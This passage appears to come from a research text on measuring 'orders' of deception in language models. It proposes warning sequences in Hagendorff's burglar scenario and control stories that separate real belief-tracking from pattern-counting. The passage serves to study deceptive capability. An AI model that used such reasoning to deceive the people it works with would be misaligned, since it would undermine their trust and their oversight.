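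To support a claim about order n, an experimenter needs a situation in which a deceiver of order n would act differently from one of lower order. The series of warnings suggested for the two-room game would also work in Hagendorff's scenario. A third-order deceiver would lie to a trusting burglar, tell him the truth after secretly learning that someone has warned him, and lie again once the burglar discovers that the deceiver knows about the warning. A model that guessed would match all three choices one time in eight, so the experimenter would need many different stories.

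The stories should convey who knows what through separate events, such as an overheard phone call or a glimpse through a door, rather than state the nested belief outright. They also need controls, because a model could produce the third-order pattern by counting discoveries and switching between lie and truth each time. In a control story, the friend's warning might go to the wrong address and never reach the burglar. A model that tracks the burglar's beliefs would keep lying, while one that counts warnings would switch to the truth.
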